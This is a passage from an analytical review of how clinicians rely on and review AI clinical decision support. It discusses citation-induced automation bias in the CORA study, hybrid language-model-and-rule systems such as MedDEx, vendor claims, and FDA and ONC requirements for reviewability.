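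By the usual standard the system was a success, with physicians' accuracy rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

Average accuracy can't show how well physicians told good advice from bad, so Chanda and colleagues used two further measures. Both ignore the decisions in which the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong at the start. Relative AI reliance is the share of physicians' wrong answers that they replaced with CORA's correct one:

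$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to CORA's correct answer}}{\text{physician wrong at first, CORA right}} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of physicians' right answers that they kept when CORA disagreed and was wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept the correct answer}}{\text{physician right at first, CORA wrong}} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

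A physician with perfect judgement would score 100% on both, while one who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The participants scored in between, so they were not deferring blindly. But their behaviour differed greatly depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
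|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians had the right answer and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation and in 2 of 25 cases without one. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration, and warn that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation.

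Physicians who saw no supportive citation also failed to adopt correct advice in 33 of 50 cases, so the 92% doesn't show that they were good at detecting errors. They rejected most of CORA's advice, right or wrong, while physicians who saw a supportive citation accepted most of it. Apparent support mainly changed how willing physicians were to switch, and did much less to help them judge whether they should. Chanda and colleagues cite a similar result, in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses.

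This may be because, as in the three-exit maze, CORA displayed evidence for only one option, while a multiple-choice question asks for the best of several. A textbook passage might accurately describe how the chosen disease causes a red, scaly rash even though another option causes it more often. The passage would be relevant, but the physician would be wrong to think it settles the question.

Chanda and colleagues are not quite consistent about whose mistake this is. They write that the failure does not lie in physicians' judgement of citations, but also that physicians did not reliably distinguish relevant sources from sources that proved the answer. The second statement seems to fit the data better. They also write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That is too strong, because guidelines and textbooks sometimes differ from an exam's answer key, and some citations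 may have supported an answer that the key counted as wrong.

### How far the CORA result can be trusted

The most alarming figures, 34.8% and 92.0%, come from 48 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also did not control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted the first choice may have been more willing to find support for the alternative. In that case, the doubt would explain both the rating and the switch, and the citation would have had little effect. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages.

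Every participant saw citations, so the study can't show whether the wrong answers would have been less persuasive without them. The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because nobody answered the questions a second time without CORA. Some physicians might have corrected themselves by thinking again or by reading a guideline.

Physicians probably checked more carefully than they would at work, because they had to rate every passage before they could continue and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor on a ward can ignore the citations. But the screen also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and seeing them might have helped physicians judge how much weight each passage deserved.

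The questions were also favourable to CORA. The researchers drew them only from the 45.5% of the full set for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient. Each question supplied the facts about the patient in a short text. The citations led to medical literature, so clinicians could use them to check whether a treatment suits a disease, but not whether the record describes the patient correctly. A link into the chart helps with the second check but not the first.

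### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Fok and Weld argue that a clinician can accept wrong advice without having relied on the AI too much. They call judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right "outcome-graded reliance", and object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance", under which it is appropriate to follow whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the person can know at the time.

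The CORA results look different by that standard. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, and CORA was right in 171 of them. It was right in 121 of the 144 decisions where a citation seemed supportive, and still in 50 of the 75 where none did. Physicians rejected most of CORA's advice in those 75 decisions, which was, on average, a mistake.

The published counts also allow a comparison of three strategies across all 736 decisions:

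| Strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What physicians did with CORA | 608 (82.6%) |
| Copy CORA's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |
| Choose the right answer whenever either party had it | 692 (94.0%) |

Physicians using CORA did worse than CORA alone, so the citations did not make the combination better than either one alone. The bottom row shows how much better the physicians could have done with a reliable way to tell whether they or CORA was right.

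Hospitals shouldn't conclude that doctors ought to copy the software. The table counts all errors equally, but one missed melanoma may matter more than several misclassified rashes. CORA's advantage was also measured on exam questions, where it and the clinicians read the same text. At the bedside, a clinician can examine the patient and may know about a drug missing from the record. A clinician who always accepts the advice also provides no check on it, even if each acceptance is sensible.

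The choice of denominator matters for the same reason. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians act as a safeguard needs the rate of harm among cases where the AI could have misled them, not among all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance. By a strict definition, adopting the AI's error caused harm in 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it was possible. In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer when given wrong advice in 17 decisions, which is 2.3% of all decisions and 35% of those in which it could have happened.

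Clinicians need to know when the system is likely to be wrong so they can decide, case by case, whether to follow its advice or their own judgment. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a clinician who always sides with whichever is more accurate overall can't do better than that one alone. Fok and Weld compare this with a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snow. Experienced photographers override it there because they know how it performs in that kind of scene. The equivalent for a clinician would be knowing the system's record on patients similar to the current one.

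*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial, offers some support for providing this kind of information. Physicians who saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. Because the two kinds of information were given together, the trial can't show that the case-specific rating caused the higher scores, though Fok and Weld's reasoning suggests that it did.

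### Trust ratings

Other studies of explanations measure whether clinicians trust the advice. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) tested atomic fact-checking, a promising method that splits a recommendation into single claims and links each one to a guideline. A paragraph on cancer treatment might become separate claims about the stage at which a drug is suitable, its dose and the tests a patient needs first. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a clinician can check a narrow claim against a passage far more easily than a whole paragraph.

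In the randomised trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. Atomic fact-checking raised the share expressing trust from 26.9% at baseline to 66.5%. This was a large effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making advice transparent.

These ratings show that clinicians find the format convincing, but not that they reject more bad recommendations. In the CORA results, the citations that made physicians readier to accept correct advice were also associated with accepting wrong advice. A rise of 40 percentage points in trust is a hazard rather than an improvement if trust in unsound recommendations rose as much as trust in sound ones. Separate trust ratings from the trial for right and wrong recommendations, along with clinicians' decisions, would show whether the format helps them reject bad advice.

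*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) has the same limitation. Thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that quotes the guideline passages it relies on, across ten rounds of cancer cases. They preferred UroBot and rated its sources easier to verify (84% against 35%). The preference was probably justified, because UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%) and 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist. But since UroBot gave better advice as well as better sources, the comparison can't show what the sources contributed. It also doesn't show whether the urologists noticed the 27% of UroBot's recommendations that were wrong.

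People can trust an answer just because it has citations. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Physicians would surely spot a random citation more often than non-experts would, if they opened it.

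## What happens when a language model reads the chart and rules decide?

In a hybrid system, a language model reads or writes text and rules compute the finding. The language model can interpret a letter from another hospital, which rules can't, and the rules apply simple definitions, which language models sometimes misapply, as Gemini did with KDIGO's. A hybrid can also make checking easier. The physicians who used CORA had to decide whether a textbook passage proved an answer, while a hybrid's user only has to confirm that a passage in the chart contains a certain value.

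### From the chart to the finding

Suppose the invented kidney patient spent a few days in another hospital three weeks ago, and the discharge letter gives a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The current hospital's rule uses a value from before admission as the baseline if one is available, and otherwise the lowest value of the current stay. Software can fetch the 0.9 and the 1.3 because the laboratory system stores them as numbers. The 1.2 appears only in the letter, so a language model has to extract it.

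The model receives the letter and a list of the inputs the rule needs. For each input, it returns the value, its date and the passage that contains them. A clinician can open the passage and confirm within seconds that it reports, for example, a creatinine of 1.2 for this patient on that date. But the passage can't show whether the chart contains another value the model missed.

The rules then compute the finding from the extracted and stored values. At this step, the clinician can use the rule trace to repeat the arithmetic or dispute the choice of baseline.

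In some systems, a language model then puts the rules' result into words. It might turn "criteria met" into "acute kidney injury, probably caused by trimethoprim", which adds a cause that no rule computed. The clinician can catch the added cause by comparing the sentence with the rules' result, if the screen displays both. Using a fixed template instead of a language model to write the sentence would avoid the problem.

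Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe a system of this kind, MedDEx, which applies treatment guidelines. They write the process as four equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\hat{s}, e) &= M(\text{read}, x, P) \\
s &= \hat{s} \cup F(e) \\
O &= R(s) \\
y &= M(\text{write}, x, s, G_O)
\end{aligned}
$$

The language model $M$ reads the record $x$ and returns values $\hat{s}$ for the conditions $P$ on which the guideline depends, along with raw evidence $e$, such as the size of a tumour. Rules $F$ compute further facts from the evidence, such as the cancer's stage, and $s$ is the resulting description of the patient. The rule executor $R$ follows the guideline's branches to the permitted decisions $O$. The model then writes the answer $y$ using the matching part of the guideline, $G_O$. Since $M$ appears only in the first and last equations, no language model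 chooses the branch.

Lu and colleagues point out that the executor always follows the same path for identical inputs, but its input is $s$, which the model produces from the chart. If the model reads a letter in the chart differently on two runs, the same patient can get two different findings, with no error in either trace.

### Rules compared with prompting

Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the code for each guideline. They checked the code against the guideline, revised it, and froze it as a "rule pack" before testing. They then compared MedDEx with methods that let the language model decide, such as plain prompting, retrieval of guideline passages, and groups of simulated specialists that discuss the case. In each comparison, every method used the same small open model and guideline content.

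There were three sets of cases. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees, and MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases based on 440 trees. LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer records in Chinese and English, each with the treating clinician's plan. The results below are for the model Qwen3-8B.

| Cases | Measure | MedDEx | Best method in which the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE | Correct option chosen | 69.7% | 69.4% |
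| MEGA-CDP | Agreement with the guideline's conclusion | 96.3 | 83.7 |
| LungCURE, English | Agreement with the clinician's plan | 55.8 | 49.6 |

MedDEx had a large advantage on MEGA-CDP but almost none on MedGUIDE, where the rules often leave several options open and the model has to choose between them. However, it needed only 2 model calls per MedGUIDE question, compared with about 21 for one of the specialist groups. On the Chinese version of LungCURE, an earlier hybrid called LCAgent scored higher than MedDEx with this model (57.4 against 53.9).

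In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues tested the decision step alone. They gave the rules and a language model the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage, and had each choose among nine treatment scenarios. The rules matched the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 38.3% when given a list of scenarios and 59.5% when the prompt also included the guideline's entry rules word for word. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not improve on this, and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the rules did (94.2%), so most of its errors were in choosing between scenarios within a group.

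This is good evidence that rules apply a written guideline more reliably than small models do. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether the much larger models that drafted the rules would also apply them badly. The measure of agreement is rough, because a keyword program inferred which scenario each clinician had chosen. In the fifth of cases where the rules' answer differed from the clinician's, the rules may have been wrong, the program may have misclassified the plan, or the clinician may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

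The design's most useful feature for someone challenging a result is that it narrows down where an error occurred. In one LungCURE case, a surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour, one nearby lymph node contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation that the drug osimertinib targets. MedDEx recorded all three facts and recommended osimertinib after surgery, as the clinician had. LCAgent also recommended osimertinib, but recorded the lymph node as free of cancer. A clinician who saw that entry could correct it without disputing the whole recommendation. Lu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would notice the error.

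### The same rules with worse inputs

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the same deterministic, readable rules but gave them progressively worse inputs. With the full system, the rules chose the same scenario as the clinician in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 65.3% when the model worked out the cancer's stage itself, and to 54.5% when it no longer did so in a separate step. When a free-text profile replaced the structured list of facts, agreement fell to 24.7%.

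Small errors add up because a rule usually needs several inputs. If a model extracts each of four inputs correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.885$$

In the other 11.5% of cases, at least one input is wrong, but the trace looks just as exact as when every input is right. MedDEx describes a lung cancer patient using about nine facts, and at the same accuracy, all nine would be right only 76% of the time.

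The errors may not be independent, because a badly written chart may cause several at once. If they always occurred together, all four inputs would be right in 97% of cases, and if they never did, in 88%. The figure that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case. In MedDEx's cancer staging, the errors behaved almost as if they were independent. With the model Qwen2.5-7B on English records, the system got the tumour category right 52.5% of the time, the lymph node category 70.8% and the distant spread category 67.4%. If these errors were independent, all three categories would be right in 25.1% of cases. The whole stage, which combines them, was right in 26.9%.

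An accuracy of 97% is realistic for simple facts. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, tested five models on 300 German radiology reports from a Swiss hospital. The models were 95.7% to 97.6% accurate at recording whether cancer had spread to particular parts of the body, compared with 98.4% for human coders. Judging whether the cancer had responded to treatment takes more interpretation, and the best model was 78.3% accurate at this, compared with 86.0% for the humans. If one of the four inputs required such a judgement, the chance that all four are right would fall to about 71%.

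Even the 97% accuracy is just a few points above what a program would have scored by answering "absent" every time. That program would have been 92.7% accurate, because only 193 of the 2,634 body sites in the test contained metastases. The published scores imply that the most accurate model found only about 75% of the metastases, while the human coders found about 91%. A rule that depends on whether cancer has spread would therefore often use a false "absent".

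### The letter that the model misses

A wrong input doesn't always change the finding. If the model misses the 1.2 in the letter, the kidney alert still fires, because KDIGO's first condition doesn't depend on the baseline. The letter would still matter to the doctor, because it suggests that 1.3 is close to normal for this patient and that the 0.9 is the unusual result.

Missing the letter would change the outcome if the second result were 1.4 and came 72 hours after the first, so that no two samples fell within the 48-hour window.

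| Line of the trace | Model finds the 1.2 | Model misses the 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.2, other hospital, three weeks ago | 0.9, lowest of this stay |
| Rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours | No two samples within 48 hours | No two samples within 48 hours |
| At least 1.5 times baseline | 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 1.17. Not met | 1.4 ÷ 0.9 = 1.56. Met |
| Conclusion | Criteria not met | Acute kidney injury: criteria met |

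Every line on the right is correct arithmetic on a real laboratory result, and a link from the 0.9 would open a genuine report. The problem is the same as an omission in a generated summary, but here it is hidden behind a calculation that looks trustworthy. The only clue is that the baseline comes from the current stay. A doctor who knows about the earlier admission might notice the problem, especially if the trace showed "no earlier value found" instead of filling the gap without comment.

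MedDEx partly handles this problem by allowing its model to return "unknown" for a few facts, including the tumour's cell type and the patient's general fitness, so that the written answer can mention the gap. But Lu and colleagues tested the system with default values for missing information, and did not test a version that makes no decision in such cases.

### Withholding a judgement without a quotation

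Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested a system that does decline to decide. It checks doctors' bills, but divides the work much as a clinical hybrid does. Rules check whether each billed code exists in the fee catalogue, whether the quantity is within the limit, and whether two codes exclude each other. A language model reads the notes and judges whether they support each billed service, contradict it or lack required information. If the judgement is "supports" or "contradicts", the model must quote the notes word for word. Software then searches the notes for the quotation and, if it isn't there, records that the system has no adequate basis for a decision. Engineers call this failing closed, because the system withholds approval when a check fails.

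The researchers ran four open models on 36 short, artificial cases, with and without the catalogue's list of what the notes must document. Across all runs, the quotation check withheld 21 judgements, of which 19 were correct. In one case, the doctor had billed for an examination, but the notes explicitly recorded that none had taken place. The model Gemma correctly flagged a contradiction but quoted nothing, so the system classed the case as impossible to evaluate when it should have rejected the bill.

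The check therefore discarded far more good judgements than bad ones, partly because it tests whether the quoted words occur in the notes, not whether they prove the point. Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that a single matching letter would pass. The ward note's remark about the kidney patient's bloods would also pass.

Hölter and colleagues also had each model do the whole job in one request, with neither the rule checks nor the quotation check. Adding up their results for the four models gives this comparison:

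| | Full system | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes, out of 144 | 111 | 118 |
| Bills wrongly approved | 6 | 16 |

The full system was right slightly less often but wrongly approved fewer bills. That could be a good trade-off if a person reviews whatever the system withholds. However, most of the drop in wrong approvals came from one model, MedGemma, which went from 14 to 5. Each model ran only once, and no human reviewers took part.

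The rules did prevent the full system from reaching an outcome that contradicted its recorded checks, because it derives the outcome from those checks. A model working alone made this mistake in one case, where a doctor billed a code that wasn't in the catalogue. The model recorded that no rule applied to the code but approved the bill anyway.

The most promising result is that the models noticed more missing information when their instructions listed what the catalogue requires. Fourteen billed items lacked something required, so the four models had 56 chances in total to notice. They did so 44 times with the requirements listed and 29 times without. Because a rule names the facts it needs, software can use it to report when one is missing, which a free-text summary doesn't allow.

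A hospital could use this for the kidney patient by making an earlier creatinine a required input. If the model missed the letter, the screen would show a gap instead of an alert based on 0.9. The same gap would appear for every patient who has no earlier result, and clinicians might come to dismiss it as routinely as they do drug interaction alerts.

### When a language model drafts the rules

A language model can also help write the rules. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a method that learns rules from structured patient data. The model receives statistics from the data and a list of medically plausible thresholds, which a language model also generates. It drafts a short program, is given the patients the program misclassified, and makes small edits. Software keeps every working version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data. The finished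 program runs without a language model, so the same patient values always give the same answer.

Xu and colleagues compared the method with CORELS, an established program that learns readable rule lists. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a rule finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. When trained on only ten patients to predict depression from blood measurements, the new method scored 0.623 and CORELS scored 0.411. The new method also beat CORELS with larger samples, though several less readable methods overtook it when they had more data.

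A rule that labels everyone depressed would have an F1 of 0.667 on this task, because half the people in the data have depression. When Xu and colleagues compared language models as drafters of the rules, the highest F1 was 0.664. The highest-scoring rules, drafted by GPT-5.5, identified 89.9% of the people with depression but correctly cleared only 19.2% of those without it. A clinician could read every line of such a program and see which threshold a patient had crossed, but the program would still wrongly flag about four in five people without depression.

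The method addresses two older complaints about rules. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked reasons, and here each branch carries a comment explaining it. The Boston hospital had no record of the edit that disabled its lead-screening reminder, while this method stores each version with the reason for the change. But a language model also writes the reasons, and the automatic checks confirm only that the code is valid and loads, not that the medical explanation is true. A plausible but false reason could be worse than none, because a maintainer might believe it and keep a bad rule. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that being able to audit a program does not guarantee that it is safe.

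They also filled in missing numbers with the average for that measurement. If a hospital did the same, a rule trace could show a value that nobody had measured.

### What developers claim

Several companies sell hybrid systems on the promise that clinicians can read and challenge the logic. In *Why “Black Box” AI isn’t enough for providers*, Burke (2025), chief product officer of Reveleer, makes this claim for the company's software, which suggests diagnoses that a patient's record may support. A model extracts evidence from the chart, he writes, and more than 3,300 formulas then determine what to suggest. Burke claims that clinicians can read, validate and adjust these formulas within minutes. In his example, a formula suggests diabetes if A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is above 6.5 and fasting glucose is above 200.

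Because the logic in this example is readable, a doctor could see immediately that the formula would miss many people with diabetes. The usual diagnostic criteria accept either test alone and set the fasting threshold at 126 mg/dL. The formula may only be an illustration. Burke's evidence is a company figure that "noise" was 26% with the new product and 46% with its predecessor. He doesn't say how it was measured, and fewer irrelevant suggestions wouldn't show that clinicians reject the wrong ones.

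The records company Altera makes a similar claim without offering data. Its article *Trust but verify* promises that fixed checks will make it clear why the software flagged a value and which rule applied, and that the AI will flag an issue when unsure instead of guessing. It also explains that language models have no built-in way to distinguish what they know from what they infer. Some other check must therefore detect the uncertainty, and Hölter and colleagues' results show how crude such a check can be.

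Anders, the chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, goes further in *AI Can Predict. It Cannot Practice Medicine. That’s an Architecture Problem*. He argues that rules should be the source of truth and that language models should only communicate the results, but he offers no data. He also writes that a diagnosis is either supported by the record or it isn't. That is true of KDIGO's threshold, but not of the cause of the kidney patient's creatinine rise, which the record may not establish.

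### Two engines that read the same report

In another design, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a sponsored post, a rule-based language engine and a language model each read the same radiology report without access to the other's conclusion. If they agree and the agreement meets a set threshold, the software proceeds automatically, for example by notifying the care team. If they disagree, the case goes to a person. Because the rule engine reads the report itself instead of using the language model's extraction, its trace can start from the report's words.

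According to the post, language models were 81% to 85% accurate on more than 2,000 reports from over 40 hospital systems, and where the two engines agreed the error rate was below 1%. It doesn't give the share of reports on which they disagreed, but the other figures set a minimum. Let $d$ be that share. A model with 85% accuracy is wrong on 15% of reports. It is wrong on at most 1% of the reports where the engines agree, and at worst on all the others, so

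$$0.15 \leq 0.01(1-d) + d$$

This gives $d \geq 0.14$. With 81% accuracy, the minimum rises to 0.18. If all the figures come from the same reports, at least one report in seven would still need a person.

*Reducing the Validation Burden with Safe and Trustworthy Automation*, a page by the company Eon about its version of this design, estimates that a large health system has 23,000 examinations a year with incidental findings to validate. With the software, at least 3,200 of them would go to staff, which would greatly reduce their work if the claims are true. If the software got 1% of the rest wrong, it would act on up to about 200 wrong findings a year without review. Eon also claims that reviewing a disputed case takes less than a minute, but it offers no measure of reviewers' accuracy to show whether such fast reviews are efficient or careless.

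Agreement between the engines is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Engines that work differently may well do so when a sentence is ambiguous. But both read the same report, so if the radiologist didn't mention a nodule, both will miss it and no person will review the case.

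## What do regulators require clinicians to be able to review?

American law encourages developers to make clinical decision support reviewable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from these rules, partly on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A company can still sell software that fails this condition, but the software counts as a device and may need FDA clearance.

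The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. This guidance of 29 January replaced a version of 6 January, with only a minor correction. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
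3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy Criterion 4 in other ways than those the FDA suggests.

### What the FDA recommends showing

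For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends four groups of information, in the software or its labelling. Here is what they might look like for the invented kidney patient:

| Recommended information | Creatinine alert | Generated summary |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Flags possible kidney injury in adult inpatients, for ward clinicians | Condenses the chart, for ward clinicians |
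| Required inputs, how to obtain them, and their quality | Creatinine results with sample times | The types of note and result that reach the model |
| Method, the data behind it, and validation results | KDIGO's 2012 criteria and the evidence for them | The type of model, its data and how it performed in tests |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | 0.9 and 1.3, 36 hours apart; urine volume not tested | Passages from the chart; any expected results that were missing |

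Following the second row could prevent some of the errors described earlier. For example, a clinician who knew that a summary came from a tool like the Dutch one, which received laboratory results only through notes, would have a reason to open the results. The fourth row, which calls for a message such as "no earlier value found", would apply to the missed letter from the other hospital.

The FDA also recommends plain language, with the most decision-relevant information first and further detail available on request. It wants clinicians to know how the software's logic applied to the particular patient, for example how the patient's data matched a guideline's criteria. A rule trace shows this well, but the FDA does not require one. It accepts statistical modelling and AI as methods, and its recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is.

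At a public briefing on 11 March, FDA officials said that software that uses a large language model may meet Criterion 4, one of the conditions for exemption from regulation as a medical device, if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The exemption therefore does not depend on whether software is deterministic. The FDA's position is closer to that of Ploug and Holm, who argued that even an opaque system can be contestable, than to that of developers who treat visible rules as the only basis for a challenge.

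### Examples that pass and fail

The FDA's examples show the level of detail it has in mind. One program that meets Criterion 4 lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guidelines it applies, describes how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. Another suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily steps. It warns the clinician about days without step data and highly variable measurements, either of which could affect the suggestions.

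A third example is a tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full study reports, a short account of each study's strength, and the studies that most closely match the patient. An otherwise similar tool for depression fails the requirement because, although its inputs are clear, it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. The comparison suggests that a bare list of references would not be enough.

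The other failing example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA objects that the clinician can't tell which information from the record the algorithm used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The developer could presumably provide this information without replacing the algorithm with written rules.

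None of these examples tests whether clinicians find errors. The law covers what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. At the briefing, officials had no specific recommendations on what such testing should show, although the FDA may ask for it when there is doubt about Criterion 4. A developer could therefore provide everything on the list without knowing whether it helps clinicians find errors. This gap is serious because physicians using CORA usually switched from a right answer to a wrong one when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

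### Time pressure and automation bias

The FDA counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias. It expects this bias to increase in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information, and cites a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support.

For this reason, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet Criterion 4, however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations. An alert for sepsis or stroke is a device even if its rule is as simple as the creatinine rule. Software that predicts events such as heart attacks years ahead may qualify for lenient treatment, but software that predicts them within the next 24 hours doesn't. Officials added at the briefing that the FDA has no fixed 24-hour limit, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. The test is whether the clinician has time to consider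 the basis for the recommendation.

Time to read a finding is a sensible minimum, since clinicians need it to challenge the finding. But time alone may not make them check, because workload had no clear effect on automation bias among the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

The FDA's list of exempt functions includes drug interaction warnings that meet Criterion 4, although clinicians override most drug interaction warnings. The agency judges whether a clinician is expected to have enough time for a review, which is easier to establish than whether the clinician uses that time to review.

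### Does a summary get less scrutiny than a rule?

Summaries can meet Criterion 3 more easily. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that meet it. In one example, software collects possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a clinician assemble discharge papers. The guidance quotes a similar phrase from a 2014 government report, so the category predates today's language models. None of the guidance's examples covers a model that selects which facts about a patient to mention.

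Software that states a specific diagnosis or treatment fails Criterion 3, because the FDA considers that it directs the clinician's judgement. Since January 2026, however, the agency has not intended to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device.

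The creatinine alert might not qualify. Its message, "Acute kidney injury: criteria met", points to one diagnosis, but a rise caused by trimethoprim without kidney injury is a reasonable alternative. In the FDA's example of diagnostic software, a single diagnosis is acceptable when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The developer could solve this by changing the message to "Creatinine rose 0.4 mg/dL in 36 hours. Consider kidney injury or a drug effect", which would also prompt the clinician to look for the cause.

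There is a further doubt under Criterion 1, because the FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. Its examples include software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated blood tests, over 24 hours, for troponin, a marker of heart damage. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes creatinine, can be exempt. Two creatinine results 36 hours apart look more like the daily panel, though the FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

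The sentence "Renal function broadly stable" names no diagnosis and recommends no treatment, but it could lead a doctor to do nothing about a 44% rise in creatinine. If it is part of an exempt summary, the FDA's Criterion 4 still applies, but that criterion concerns the basis for recommendations, and a developer could argue that a summary makes none. The FDA doesn't specify how much of a summary's basis the clinician must then be able to review.

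The FDA's closest example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for this software and expects a professional to review, revise and finalise the text. The example does not address summaries that influence a decision without making a recommendation.

A summary that influences a decision can receive less regulatory scrutiny than a rule that states one. The difference is smaller than it was before January 2026, because many single recommendations now avoid enforcement too. But the summary still needs the scrutiny more, because a reassuring sentence may not show the clinician that a decision is at stake, and so is harder to challenge than a rule's explicit claim.

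### Certified record systems

A separate set of American requirements applied to electronic record systems, for which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that hospitals and doctors have a strong reason to use certified systems because some Medicare payments depend on it.

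The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, divided decision support into two kinds, predictive and evidence-based. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, defines predictive decision support as software that relies on algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data. Evidence-based decision support covers other software actively presented to users to inform a patient's care, such as a reminder based on a guideline.

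This division differs from the one between probabilistic and deterministic software. A printed risk score is deterministic, but it could count as predictive if its developers derived the points from patient data.

Under HTI-1, certified systems had to support source attributes, which are standard facts about where a decision-support tool came from. Evidence-based tools had 13, including the guideline or research behind the tool, its developer, its funding, its revision dates, and whether it used data such as race or date of birth. Predictive tools had 31, including purpose, inputs, unsuitable uses, validation and measured performance. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes for predictive tools to a nutrition label.

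Source attributes were of limited use to a clinician treating one patient. They could show that a hospital's creatinine rule used KDIGO's 2012 criteria, but not that it had used 0.9 as this patient's baseline. HTI-1 also required access for only a limited set of identified users, which didn't have to include every clinician on the ward. The attributes were probably more useful to the people who choose and maintain the software, for example when a guideline changes.

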